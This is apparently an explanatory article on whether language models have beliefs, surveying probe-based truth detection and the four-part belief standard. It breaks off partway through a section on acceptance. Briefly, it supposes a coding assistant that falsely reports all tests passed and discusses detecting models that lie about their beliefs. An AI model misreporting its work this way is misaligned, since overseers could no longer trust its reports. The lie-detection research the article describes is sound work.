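# Objections to checklist standards for attributing beliefs to language models

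## Beliefs, internal states and behaviour in language models

People who build and test large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often say that a model knows that Paris is in France or thinks that a user is joking. To make such talk exact, some researchers propose a checklist standard, a fixed list of functional criteria that a state must meet to count as a belief. Functional criteria concern what causes a state and what the state causes, regardless of what it is made of. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes the best-known list, which applies four criteria to representations inside the model: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

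Some critics of checklist standards argue that belief depends on how a whole system behaves, so no single internal state could settle whether a model has a particular belief. Others doubt that models have beliefs at all. To follow the dispute, a reader needs a rough understanding of what happens inside a model and what philosophers mean by belief.

### How a model turns text into probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the prompt "New Orleans is in", an example from Herrmann and Levinstein, the model first replaces each token with a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a long series of computing stages, called layers, and each layer revises every list. Part of the revision brings in information from earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. For example, the list for "Orleans" takes in information from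 "New", which helps to distinguish the American city from the French one. The rest of the revision works on each token's list separately.

An activation is the list of numbers the network computes at one layer while it processes a text. When researchers talk about looking inside a model, they mostly mean looking at its activations. They can record every activation, change some of them and see how the output changes, more precisely than anyone can with a living brain. They can also train a probe, a separate classifier that predicts some property, such as truth, from the activations.

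The prediction of the next token rests entirely on the last token's activation at the last layer. From it the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a final step turns the scores into probabilities, numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, give the formula. If token *k* has the score *x*ₖ, its probability is

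*p*ₖ = exp(*x*ₖ / *T*) / Σᵢ exp(*x*ᵢ / *T*)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. *T* is the "temperature", which the user can set. A low temperature piles the probability onto the front-runners and a high one spreads it out. After "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a very low one. To write a passage, the software draws a token in a weighted lottery, adds it to the end of the text and runs the computation again.

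### From text predictor to assistant

Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that govern these computations. In the first phase, pretraining, an automatic procedure goes through trillions of words of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gives more probability to the token that actually came next. This produces a base model, which Millière and Buckner's 2026 survey, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describes as a completion engine that continues text plausibly but cannot reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Developers then make the model usable through post-training. They train it further on sample conversations, then on human rankings of its answers that favour the helpful, honest and harmless ones.

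The assistant this process creates is one of many characters the network can produce. Pretraining text includes pirates' speeches and doctors' notes, and a base model can continue either. A persona is a character that a model presents because of its training or its prompt. Post-training makes the assistant the default persona, but a developer can set another with a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation.

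A model's activations differ with the persona it adopts. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models play 275 roles, from consultant to leviathan, and answer the same 240 questions in each. For each role, they averaged the activations over the answers that sufficiently expressed it, then looked for the main ways the averages differed. In all three models, the largest difference ran from fantastical characters at one end to roles much like the default assistant at the other. Shifting activations slightly towards the fantastical end made the models more likely to take on a role completely and stop identifying as an AI. Models also drifted away from the assistant persona without this intervention when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed the model to reflect on its own workings. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training ties a model only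 loosely to its assistant persona.

Language models can play different characters, which complicates any talk of what "the model" believes. Suppose a system prompt tells a model to play a medieval astronomer, and the model writes that the Sun circles the Earth. The claim suits the character, but that doesn't show that anything believes it. A theory of belief for language models has to specify whether the believer would be the network, the assistant, or whichever character the prompt has set up.

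### Belief and credence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) defines belief broadly, as taking something to be the case or regarding it as true. Belief in this sense doesn't require conviction or reflection. Most people who have a coffee mug on their desk believe it is there but hardly ever think about it. They believe a proposition, which is what a sentence expresses. For example, "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition in different words.

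Belief also seems to come in degrees, called credences, which are written as numbers from 0 (certainty that a proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). One traditional way to measure a credence is through betting. Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed has a credence of 0.75 that it is open, and should pay at most 75 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it is. Philosophers disagree about how credence relates to plain belief. Some say that a person with one ticket in a huge lottery may have a credence of 0.9999 that it will lose without quite believing that it will.

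A language model assigns a probability between 0 and 1 to each possible next piece of text, but that probability need not be a credence. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) told GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, to flip a fair coin and reply only with the result. The model gave the answer "Heads" a probability of about 0.999. This number measures how likely the word "Heads" is to come next after that instruction. If it were a credence, the model would be nearly certain that a fair coin had come up heads. A person who always says "heads" when asked to make up a coin toss is just as predictable, and may still know that the odds are even. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, had already made the more general point that knowing which words are likely to follow a sentence's opening is different from knowing the fact that the finished sentence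 states.

Perhaps a better question would yield a better number. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, suggest asking the model "Is it the case that *p*?" and comparing the ways it might agree with the ways it might disagree. Let *A* be the total probability of answers such as "yes" and "sure", and *D* the total for "no" and its equivalents. Then

credence in *p* = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

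If a model gives agreement a probability of 0.6, disagreement 0.2 and evasive or irrelevant replies the remaining 0.2, its credence is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. Keeling and Street consider the same formula and reject it because it ignores replies like "probably" and "perhaps", which also express an attitude to the proposition. There is no obvious way to combine a 70% chance of "yes" with a 12% chance of "probably" into one figure. Hofweber and colleagues leave such hedges out on purpose, because they count them as comments on the speaker's own state. Rewording is a harder problem. "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" ask about the same proposition, yet a model can give them different probabilities, and the formula gives no way to tell which wording reveals the credence. There may be a way to derive credences from token probabilities, but someone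 has to develop and defend it.

### Four views of what belief is

Behind the problem of measurement is an older disagreement about what there is to measure. Four positions recur in it.

According to representationalism, to believe something is to have an internal representation with that content that plays the right causal role. A person might store the representation in memory until they need it for a decision or inference. The obvious place to look for such a representation in a language model is its activations.

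According to interpretationism, a system has the beliefs that the best rational interpretation of its behaviour assigns to it. If a woman boards up her windows and stocks up on provisions, she believes that a hurricane may be coming, because that belief, together with some other beliefs and desires, makes sense of what she does.

*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes dispositionalism as the view that to believe something is to have a suitable pattern of dispositions across actual and possible situations. For example, someone who believes that a bridge is closed would take another road, warn a friend who asked, and be surprised to see cars driving across.

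Eliminativism says that "belief" refers to nothing real, or to nothing fit for a science of the system in question. In *Belief*, Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) compare the word, as eliminativists see it, to "phlogiston", early chemists' name for a substance they thought burning released.

### Three ways to read a criterion

People who agree on a list of criteria can still mean different things by it, just as doctors and schools can use fever differently. Doctors treat a high temperature as a sign of infection, but the infection itself is an invasion of the body by microbes. Some infected patients never run a fever, and some fevers come from a drug reaction or an autoimmune disease. A school may send home every child with a temperature above 38°C. It doesn't need a view about what infection is, or even to be right about each child, as long as the rule keeps the classrooms reasonably healthy.

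A criterion for belief can be read in the same three ways. On the constitutive reading, meeting the criterion is all or part of what it is to have a belief. On the evidential reading, meeting it is a sign of belief, as fever is a sign of infection, and can mislead. On the pragmatic reading, meeting it indicates that talking about a model's beliefs is useful, for instance for predicting or changing its output.

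Philosophers already distinguish what belief consists in from what merely goes along with it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a disposition to act as though something were true may be "tantamount to" believing it or "merely an outward sign" of the belief. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, following the philosopher William Child, draw the same distinction within interpretationism. On one version of the view, having beliefs consists in being interpretable as a believer. On a more cautious version, the systems that have beliefs are only claimed to be the same ones that can be interpreted as having them.

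Herrmann and Levinstein's wording allows all three readings. They present their criteria as requirements that a representation "must satisfy" to count as belief-like, which sounds constitutive. Elsewhere they want conditions that help to identify a representation playing the role of belief, which sounds evidential. They also write that the better a representation meets the requirements, the more "helpful" it is to think of it as belief-like, which sounds pragmatic. The mixture is partly deliberate, since they say they want a representation both to play a belief-like role in the model and to be useful to the people studying it, but it makes the standard harder to criticise or defend.

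An objection may succeed against one reading of the checklist and fail against another. A single patient with pneumonia and a normal temperature refutes the claim that infection consists in fever, but fever can still be evidence of infection. Similarly, an argument that some possible system could have beliefs without any internal state that meets the four criteria would damage the constitutive reading but not the evidential one, provided that the criteria and belief tend to go together in actual language models. The pragmatic reading would be seriously weakened if states that met all four criteria did not help predict what models do in new situations. A defender of the constitutive reading could reply to that finding that belief had simply proved less useful than hoped.

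### Why it matters what a model believes

Suppose a coding assistant reports that all the tests passed when two of them failed. The report is false, but calling it a lie presupposes, among other things, that the assistant believes otherwise. If the assistant believes that two tests failed, its report is a knowing falsehood, a statement that the model making it believes to be false. If it has no such belief, the report is a mistake, which may do as much harm but needs a different fix.

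Research on lie detection therefore needs some way to say what a model believes, and Herrmann and Levinstein give detecting deception as one of their reasons for trying to measure belief. The model's own answers are a poor guide. Hofweber and colleagues warn that their yes-or-no formula captures only "revealed" belief and will not work for a model that has learned to answer contrary to what it believes. The formula would record such a model's lies as sincere opinions. A representationalist would instead look to the model's activations, while interpretationists and dispositionalists would look to the rest of what the model does, or would do in other circumstances. An eliminativist would say that there is no belief to find, and that the false test report needs a description that leaves belief out.

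## The four-part standard: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use

Herrmann and Levinstein look for beliefs in a model's activations, but they don't claim that every belief has to be an internal representation. They accept that many theories of belief don't require this, and that people successfully attributed beliefs to one another long before anyone could observe a living brain. They look inside for a practical reason, because they think researchers have much less behaviour to go on with a language model than with a person, and much better access to what happens inside.

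### Why look inside

An economist who wants to know how confident someone is can pay for an honest answer. One way to do so uses the Brier score, a rule that began as a way to grade weather forecasts. The person announces a credence *x* in some proposition, and the economist pays

1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if the proposition is true, and 1 − *x*² dollars if it is false.

Suppose a woman's real credence that it will rain tomorrow is 0.75. If she announces 0.75, she can expect 0.75 × 0.9375 + 0.25 × 0.4375, or about 81 cents. If she announces 1, she gets a dollar if it rains and nothing if it doesn't, so she can expect only 75 cents. If she announces 0.5, she gets 75 cents whatever the weather. In general, someone with credence *c* who announces *x* can expect 1 − *c*(1 − *c*) − (*x* − *c*)² dollars, which is highest when *x* equals *c*. A scoring rule like this one is called "strictly proper"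 because announcing your real credence is the only way to maximize your expected score.

A language model can't receive money, and it isn't clear that it would care about money if it could. It also isn't clear that a model has preferences, so researchers can't infer its beliefs from its choices, as decision theorists do with people. Herrmann and Levinstein also thought that models' behaviour was too limited to make up for this, since models only produced text and did no long-term planning. Whether their behaviour is still this limited is disputed. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that methods for finding beliefs in a model's internals are too fragile. However, researchers can read and edit every activation, and each new conversation starts the model from the same state, so they can repeat an experiment exactly.

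Herrmann and Levinstein hope to find an internal representation of truth, meaning a mechanism that tags a sentence as true or false, or with some degree of confidence, and that the model uses along with other information to work out what to write. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), an earlier paper by the same two philosophers, argues that Shanahan's point that a model is built to predict words doesn't rule this out, because what a system is for is different from how it works. Evolution selects for reproduction, yet humans keep track of the truth about many things because it helps. Tracking the truth might also help a network predict text, but whether any network does so is a question for experiments.

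### How a probe works

Most of those experiments use probes. Researchers collect statements they know to be true or false, feed them to the model one at a time, and record an activation for each. They usually take it from the end of the statement, because activations at earlier tokens can't reflect what comes later. They then train the probe to predict whether each statement is true from its activation alone.

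The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

*p* = σ(**w** · **a** + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Here **a** is the activation, **w** is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts **w** and *b* until *p* is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, which researchers call a truth direction if true and false statements separate along it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) compares the method to how neuroscientists train classifiers on brain scans to decode what a person's brain is representing.

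Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but Herrmann and Levinstein explain their criteria with an imaginary model whose activations have only two, so each sentence becomes a point on a plane. For example, "Paris is in France" might land at (2, 1) and "Paris is in Japan" at (−2, 1). A probe that applies the sigmoid function σ to the first number alone would give the true statement σ(2), or about 0.88, and the false one σ(−2), or about 0.12.

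### Accuracy

A representation meets the accuracy criterion if its decoded values are mostly right about things the model should have learned. If it seems to encode plain beliefs, many of them should be true. If it seems to encode credences, they should do well under a strictly proper scoring rule. One such rule, the Brier score, gives a penalty equal to the average squared gap between the credence and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. On the imaginary plane, the probe is off by 0.12 on both sentences about Paris, for a penalty of about 0.014. A probe that always answered 0.5 would have a penalty of 0.25. If the true and false dots were thoroughly mixed, no probe of this kind could do much better than 0.25.

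Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because they want beliefs to help explain why models perform so well. If a model's supposed beliefs were mostly wrong and this made no difference to its performance, there would be little point in calling them beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein also draw on the philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that nobody can interpret a stranger's language without assuming that the stranger is mostly right about obvious matters, such as whether there are chairs in the room.

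The standard could instead require beliefs to be reasonable given the evidence, rather than accurate. A model trained on carefully falsified text could draw sensible conclusions from it and be wrong about nearly everything. Herrmann and Levinstein find this requirement philosophically tenable but difficult to apply, because it is hard to say which falsehoods a model should have picked up from most of the good text on the internet. They allow that reasonableness may be the better test for models trained on specially made data.

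Accuracy is limited as a test because researchers can only use statements whose truth is settled, which excludes "humans have free will" and "Keynesian economics is broadly correct". Among the remaining statements, truth coincides with many other properties. For example, nearly all the true ones are also easy to check online and accepted by scientists. A probe that detected either of those properties would score almost the same as one that detected truth.

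In 2023, the computer scientists Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes for accuracy alone. They assembled 6,084 statements on six subjects, including animals, cities and chemical elements. The probes were small neural networks, trained on the activations for five subjects and tested on the sixth, and they did well. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt them for LLaMA 30b, a model from Meta, and got accuracies between 69% and 97%, depending on the subject and the layer. Then they negated the statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score around 50%.

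| Layer | Scientific facts | Negated facts, no negations in training | Negated facts, some negations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Fourth from last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Eighth from last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

For the right-hand column, the training data included the original facts in their positive form and 550 negated statements about companies, and the probes still did little better than guessing. The middle column is more informative because its probes did consistently worse than guessing, which requires detecting a real pattern. They had apparently learned to detect a property that correlates with truth in ordinary statements but with falsehood in negated ones.

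### Coherence

A representation is coherent if the beliefs it encodes fit together. Plain beliefs should be logically consistent, or nearly so. Credences should obey the axioms of probability: no credence is negative, a certainty gets 1, and the credence that one or other of two incompatible propositions is true is the sum of their separate credences. It follows that

*P*(*A*) + *P*(not *A*) = 1

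and that a conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts. If a model has a credence of 0.9 that Paris is in France and 0.8 that Proust was a French author, its credence that both are true has to lie between 0.7 and 0.8.

Herrmann and Levinstein add two demands to the axioms. The representation should be "rich", meaning that a method for measuring belief in two sentences should also work on combinations of them. It should also give the same credence to different wordings of the same claim, such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". On the imaginary plane, "France contains Paris" should land about as far to the right as "Paris is in France", and "Paris is not in France" should land about as far to the left. Their vertical positions don't matter. If the negated sentence landed at (2, −1), the probe would give it 0.88 as well, and the two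 credences would add up to 1.76.

The coherence criterion is based partly on theories of rational belief, which have long required coherence, and partly on the idea that a measurement shouldn't depend on how a question is worded. Without coherence, it would also be hard to say what a model believed. If a model gave very different credences to "seven is larger than two" and "two is smaller than or equal to seven", there would be little reason to treat either number as its real view.

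Coherence has a practical attraction as well: researchers can test it without knowing any answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the credences for "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, built a whole method on this idea, called contrast-consistent search. They turned each yes-or-no question into a pair of statements, one with each answer, and trained a probe on the pairs without telling it which answers were correct. If the probe gives the two statements the probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, its penalty is

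[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + (the smaller of *p*⁺ and *p*⁻)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. The second term stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. The total penalty is 0.01 for a pair at 0.9 and 0.1, 0.25 for a pair at 0.5 and 0.5, and 1.13 for a pair at 0.9 and 0.8. Burns and colleagues first subtracted the average activation of each group, to keep the probe from just detecting the word "Yes" or "No".

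Across ten datasets, the probes were right 71.2% of the time on average, against 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one answer. In an experiment close to what a lie detector would need, the researchers put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one to make the model more likely to continue the pattern. The accuracy of UnifiedQA, one of the six models, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the information the probe relied on was still there, and the probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

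The method did much worse when Levinstein and Herrmann tried it on LLaMA 30b with simple factual sentences and their negations. The penalties were very low, but accuracy was only between 50% and 57%. Accuracy can't fall below 50% because the method doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", and researchers count whichever labelling scores higher. At the last layer, the probes gave positive sentences an average of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, whether or not they were true. The probes had learned to detect the word "not", despite the step meant to prevent this, which was enough to produce confident probabilities that added up to 1.

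A better correction might fix that fault, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a deeper problem would remain. For example, every sentence either has or lacks the property of being true and commonly believed, so the probabilities of the two cases add up to 1, just as they would for truth. Testing all the axioms would rule out some properties other than truth, but not nearly all of them. Coherence therefore can't identify beliefs without the other criteria.

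### Uniformity

Uniformity requires that the same decoding method work across subjects. A probe that detects truth in statements about cities should also detect it in statements about plants, numbers or job applicants. Suppose that on the imagined plane, true statements about numbers land at (0, 2) and false ones at (0, −2). True statements are then to the right of false ones for cities but above them for numbers, and the city probe gives a score of 0.5 to every statement about numbers. The representation would also fail uniformity if true statements about numbers were on the left and false ones on the right. A researcher could read it by reversing the scale, but would have to know when to do so.

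The criterion is meant to make it possible to discover what a model believes where nobody already knows the answer. A company that used a model to interview job applicants might want to check the model's stated reasons against what the model believed about each applicant, but it would have no labelled examples of those beliefs to train a probe on. A probe developed on cities and numbers would have to work on beliefs about applicants too.

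Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, and they concede that a model might track truth piecemeal, with different mechanisms for different subjects. Such a model would have beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like representation. What counts as uniform also depends on the tools available. If researchers learned that truth is represented in later layers for more complicated sentences, and could predict which layer to use for each, the representation could count as uniform even though no single direction worked everywhere.

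When Herrmann and Levinstein wrote, they thought there was "some weak evidence" against uniformity. It came from *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), in which Marks and Tegmark recorded activations from three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2 model as it processed simple statements about cities, Spanish words and numbers. In the two larger models, true and false statements separated clearly within most of these sets, but the direction from false to true didn't always match between sets. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction for statements that one number is larger than another was opposite to the direction for statements that one is smaller. For statements about cities and their negations, the two directions were opposite in early layers, then roughly at right angles, and aligned only in later layers.

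Marks and Tegmark suggest that a model may represent both truth and a simpler property that resembles it, such as the close association between "Beijing" and "China". "Beijing is in China" has both properties, but "Beijing is not in China" has only the association. This would also explain Levinstein and Herrmann's worse-than-chance results. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, seemed to rely less on such simpler properties, and its directions for "larger" and "smaller" were aligned. In both the 13-billion and 70-billion versions, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were more than 95% accurate on the meanings of Spanish words.

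These truth probes might merely have been detecting likely text, so Marks and Tegmark trained other probes to distinguish likely from unlikely continuations. Those probes did well on plain statements about Spanish words, where probability and truth are strongly correlated (0.95). They did worse than chance on some sets where probable statements tend to be false. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives France the highest probability of any country, which makes the statement false. The truth probes had found something beyond plausibility, but the tests used only uncontroversial statements, and Marks and Tegmark say they can't tell whether the probes detect truth or common belief.

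Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found a simple structure behind the failures with negation. They modelled the activation for each statement as

**a** ≈ **μ** + τ**t**_G + τ*p***t**_P

where **μ** is the average activation for the topic, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and *p* is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction, **t**_G, points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The other direction, **t**_P, depends on polarity, that is, on whether the statement is affirmative or negated: it points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

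In the imaginary plane, suppose **t**_G points one unit to the right and **t**_P one unit up, with the average at the centre. True affirmative statements land at (1, 1) and false ones at (−1, −1), so a probe trained only on these will learn the diagonal through them. True negated statements land at (1, −1) and false ones at (−1, 1). Both project to zero on that diagonal, so the probe can't tell them apart. If the upward component were 1.5 units instead of 1, the probe would score false negated statements above true ones and do worse than chance on them. A probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements can use the horizontal direction alone, which classifies every statement correctly.

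In Meta's LLaMA3-8B, the general direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The direction also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or" and on statements in German, though Bürger and colleagues had used none of these to find it. They found similar pairs of directions in models from Google and Mistral. These results considerably weaken the evidence against uniformity, because at least some of the mismatched directions that worried Herrmann and Levinstein could be mixtures of the same two directions.

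More recent models give similar results. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) trained probes on statements about translations, number comparisons, cities and general facts, and found an AUROC on held-out statements of 0.947 for Qwen3-14B and 0.966 for Llama-3.3-70B. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) tested whether a probe trained on plain text still worked on chat-formatted statements, and found an AUROC of 0.92 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 for Qwen 3 8B. The paper warns that the probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. A single truth direction now looks well supported for simple factual statements, but there are no agreed labels to check a probe against for the debatable questions on which people would most like to know a model's opinion.

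### Use

A representation could be accurate, coherent and uniform and still have no effect on what the model does. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine an investor whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The investor makes excellent forecasts by betting against the uncle's predictions. Those forecasts depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs, and the uncle keeps buying shares based on his own bad predictions. A probe's output could likewise depend on the model's activations without being what the model believes or acts on. The probe is trained to extract the truth from an activation by any method that works, regardless of what the model does with that activation.

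The use criterion therefore requires the model to draw on the representation, in a way that suits a belief, when it works out what to write. Researchers can test this by changing the representation and checking whether the model's answers change. Suppose that "umbrellas help keep people dry" lands well to the right on the imaginary plane. Someone tells the model that it is raining and that they could take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and it recommends the umbrella. A researcher then moves the dot to the left, the side of falsehood, and asks again. If the model now recommends the newspaper because it offers some shelter, that is evidence that the model was using the representation to give its advice. If it still recommends the umbrella, and its answers also stay the same in many similar cases, the probe has probably found a by-product that the model doesn't use.

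Marks and Tegmark ran a real version of this test. They first had to find out where to intervene, so they gave the model "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and asked whether it was true, then replaced its activations, one at a time, with those from the same sentence about Toronto. Some of the replacements that moved the answer towards "TRUE" were at the end of the statement, which suggested that information about the whole statement collects there. They then gave the model statements about Spanish words and shifted the activations at that point along various truth directions. To measure the effect, let *D* be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", averaged over many statements. For false statements pushed towards truth,

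effect = (*D* after the shift − *D* for false statements) / (*D* for true statements − *D* for false statements)

An effect of 0 means the shift did nothing, and 1 means the model labelled false statements as true with the same confidence it normally had for true ones. If *D* were −0.8 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, and a shift raised *D* for the false ones to 0.56, the effect would be 1.36/1.6, or 0.85.

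That was the actual effect in the 13-billion-parameter model of a direction learned from statements about cities and their negations. Shifting true statements the other way had an effect of 0.97. Marks and Tegmark had found this direction by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. A direction found by logistic regression, the standard way to train a linear probe, had effects of only 0.33 and 0.52, even though the two kinds of probe were about equally accurate on the Spanish words. So a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how much the model uses the direction, at least in that model. The gap in effects was much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model.

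In one control, Marks and Tegmark used the same subtraction to find a direction for likely text. It had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 in the smaller model, though it was a poor detector of truth. They think this may be because true statements about Spanish words are also the probable ones, but they list it among the results they can't explain. Their test also covered only the labelling of sentences as "TRUE" or "FALSE", which is just one of the things a belief should affect. Choosing an umbrella is closer to what Herrmann and Levinstein have in mind.

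The use requirement resembles an earlier proposal by the philosopher Jacqueline Harding about when a pattern of activations represents a property, such as whether a noun is plural. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), she requires that the pattern carry information about the property and that the system use that information to perform its task. She also requires that the pattern be able to misrepresent. The idea of carrying information is old in philosophy. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives the example of smoke, which carries information about fire, and follows Harding in linking the idea to probes: if a probe can recover a fact about the world from an activation, the activation carries information about that fact.

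Herrmann and Levinstein match Harding's information condition to their accuracy condition, and her use condition to their own. They omit her misrepresentation condition as redundant, since anything that can tag a sentence as true can also tag a false one as true. *Representation in large language models* omits it too, on the grounds that representing or misrepresenting something doesn't by itself explain why a system succeeds or fails. Harding's list has no counterpart to coherence or uniformity, because grammatical features don't need to fit together the way beliefs do.

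Use is also harder to test for beliefs than for grammar. If a researcher edits a model's representation of "People" from plural to singular, the next word should change from "are" to "is". Beliefs don't allow such simple predictions, because what someone does with a belief depends on what they want. An honest adviser and a swindler both do better if they know which investments are sound, but they will give their clients different advice. Herrmann and Levinstein conclude that a full test of use would need a better understanding of how the model works as a whole than anyone yet has.

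### How strict the standard is

All four criteria come in degrees, and Herrmann and Levinstein set no pass mark. They point out that people's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats its probes' outputs as estimates of how strongly the model's representations support a claim, without assuming that the model has one definite underlying credence. It also treats departures from coherence as something to study. Using graded criteria makes the standard easier to apply to real models but harder for them to fail. The lack of a threshold also leaves room for dispute about whether any such list is necessary or sufficient for belief.

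The standard also says almost nothing about change over time. People's beliefs mostly stay put from one day to the next, and when they do change, there is usually a reason. On the standard Bayesian account, someone who learns *E* and nothing more should move from the old credence in *A* to the old credence in *A* given *E*:

*P*_new(*A*) = *P*_old(*A* and *E*) / *P*_old(*E*)

A model's beliefs, if it has any, might shift during training as its weights change, or during a conversation as it processes what the user writes. Herrmann and Levinstein are reluctant to require stability during training. They think some stability within a conversation may be reasonable to require, but leave the question open until there are better ways to measure it.

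They are also open to the possibility that no representation in any model meets the criteria. In that case, they say, attributing beliefs to language models would be unhelpful, or at least much less helpful.

### Testing all four criteria together

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied all four criteria to language models. They trained linear probes, with controls, on two kinds of activation, the residual stream and the outputs of single attention heads. The residual stream is the list of numbers for each token that every layer revises. Attention heads, the "heads" in the title, are small units within a layer that bring in information from other tokens.

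Mendozza and Søgaard found strong accuracy in large models. Steering the activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour, which they count as evidence of use. Probes trained on diverse data found truth directions that were consistent across subjects, as uniformity requires. Coherence, which they measured with calibrated probes and by testing probes across datasets, was only moderate. The results were especially encouraging for single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have beliefs according to some standard philosophical accounts, including minimal functionalism, a pared-down version of the view that a state's causal role makes it a belief.

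This is the most direct evidence that something in current models comes close to meeting the standard. The uniformity result fits the earlier work on negation. A probe trained on a narrow set of statements can end up tracking a substitute for truth, and more varied training data removes many of these substitutes. The significance of the use result depends on how the behaviour changed. Almost any large enough change to a network's activations will alter its output, but Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion requires the specific changes that would make sense if the model had come to believe something different. Moderate coherence is harder to assess because there is no pass mark. It might be no worse than the ordinary inconsistency of human opinion, or it might mean that the probes are still partly measuring a sentence's wording.

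## Whether the four criteria are sufficient or necessary for belief

Suppose a representation in some model scored well on all four criteria. To conclude that the model has beliefs, a researcher needs one more step, which Friedman and Duede call "Common-Sense Methodology". It starts from lists of the functions that belief, desire and intention perform in everyday psychology. If an internal state performs the functions on exactly one list, the researcher concludes that it is a state of that kind. With the four-part standard as the list for belief, the argument has three premises:

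1. An internal state that performs the functions of belief, and not those of desire or intention, is a belief.
2. The functions of belief are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.
3. Probes and interventions show that a representation in the model performs these functions.

The representation is therefore a system of beliefs. The criteria apply to how it marks sentences as true or false as a whole, so an individual belief can be false even if the representation is accurate.

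The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. It treats the four criteria only as sufficient for belief. A researcher who found no representation that met them and concluded that the model had no beliefs would be assuming that they are also necessary.

### What a state does and what it is supposed to do

Premise 1 makes belief a matter of what a state does. Hofweber and colleagues think it also matters what the state is supposed to do. Imagining that you are the head chef at a French restaurant isn't defective just because it's false, but believing it is, because truth is the standard of correctness for belief. The false belief is defective however much confidence it gives you in the kitchen.

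Hofweber and colleagues argue that the standard for the internal states of a merely pre-trained network is how well they predict text, not whether they are true, because training selects them for prediction. Such a network might contain an accurate model of the world and rely on it constantly, but a simpler, false model would fully meet the standard if it predicted the text better. They think post-training can change this, because when human raters reward truthful answers, training starts to select internal states partly for their contribution to truthfulness, and those states can become beliefs.

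If they are right, two networks could score identically on all four criteria while only one had beliefs, because they were trained differently. That is hard to accept. Evolution selected human brains for reproduction, yet a flattering false belief that helps someone find a partner is still defective as a belief. So the process that produces a state doesn't simply determine its standard of correctness. If truth can be the standard for human beliefs despite their origins, it isn't clear why it couldn't be the standard for a pre-trained network's states. Still, premise 1 is a philosophical thesis about what belief is, and no probe could confirm it.

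### Acceptance without belief

Premise 2 faces a more practical difficulty. *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* (Bratman, 1992) argues that people act on what they accept as well as what they believe. Accepting a claim means treating it as settled for some purpose, without necessarily believing it. Practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context and not in another. Bratman distinguishes acceptance from merely supposing a claim or pretending that it's true.

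In *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, Soter describes a lawyer who accepts that her client is innocent while trying his case, although the evidence has convinced her that he is guilty. She can drop the assumption at brunch with friends. According to Soter, people can choose what to accept, including for moral or professional reasons, but they can't choose their beliefs in this way.

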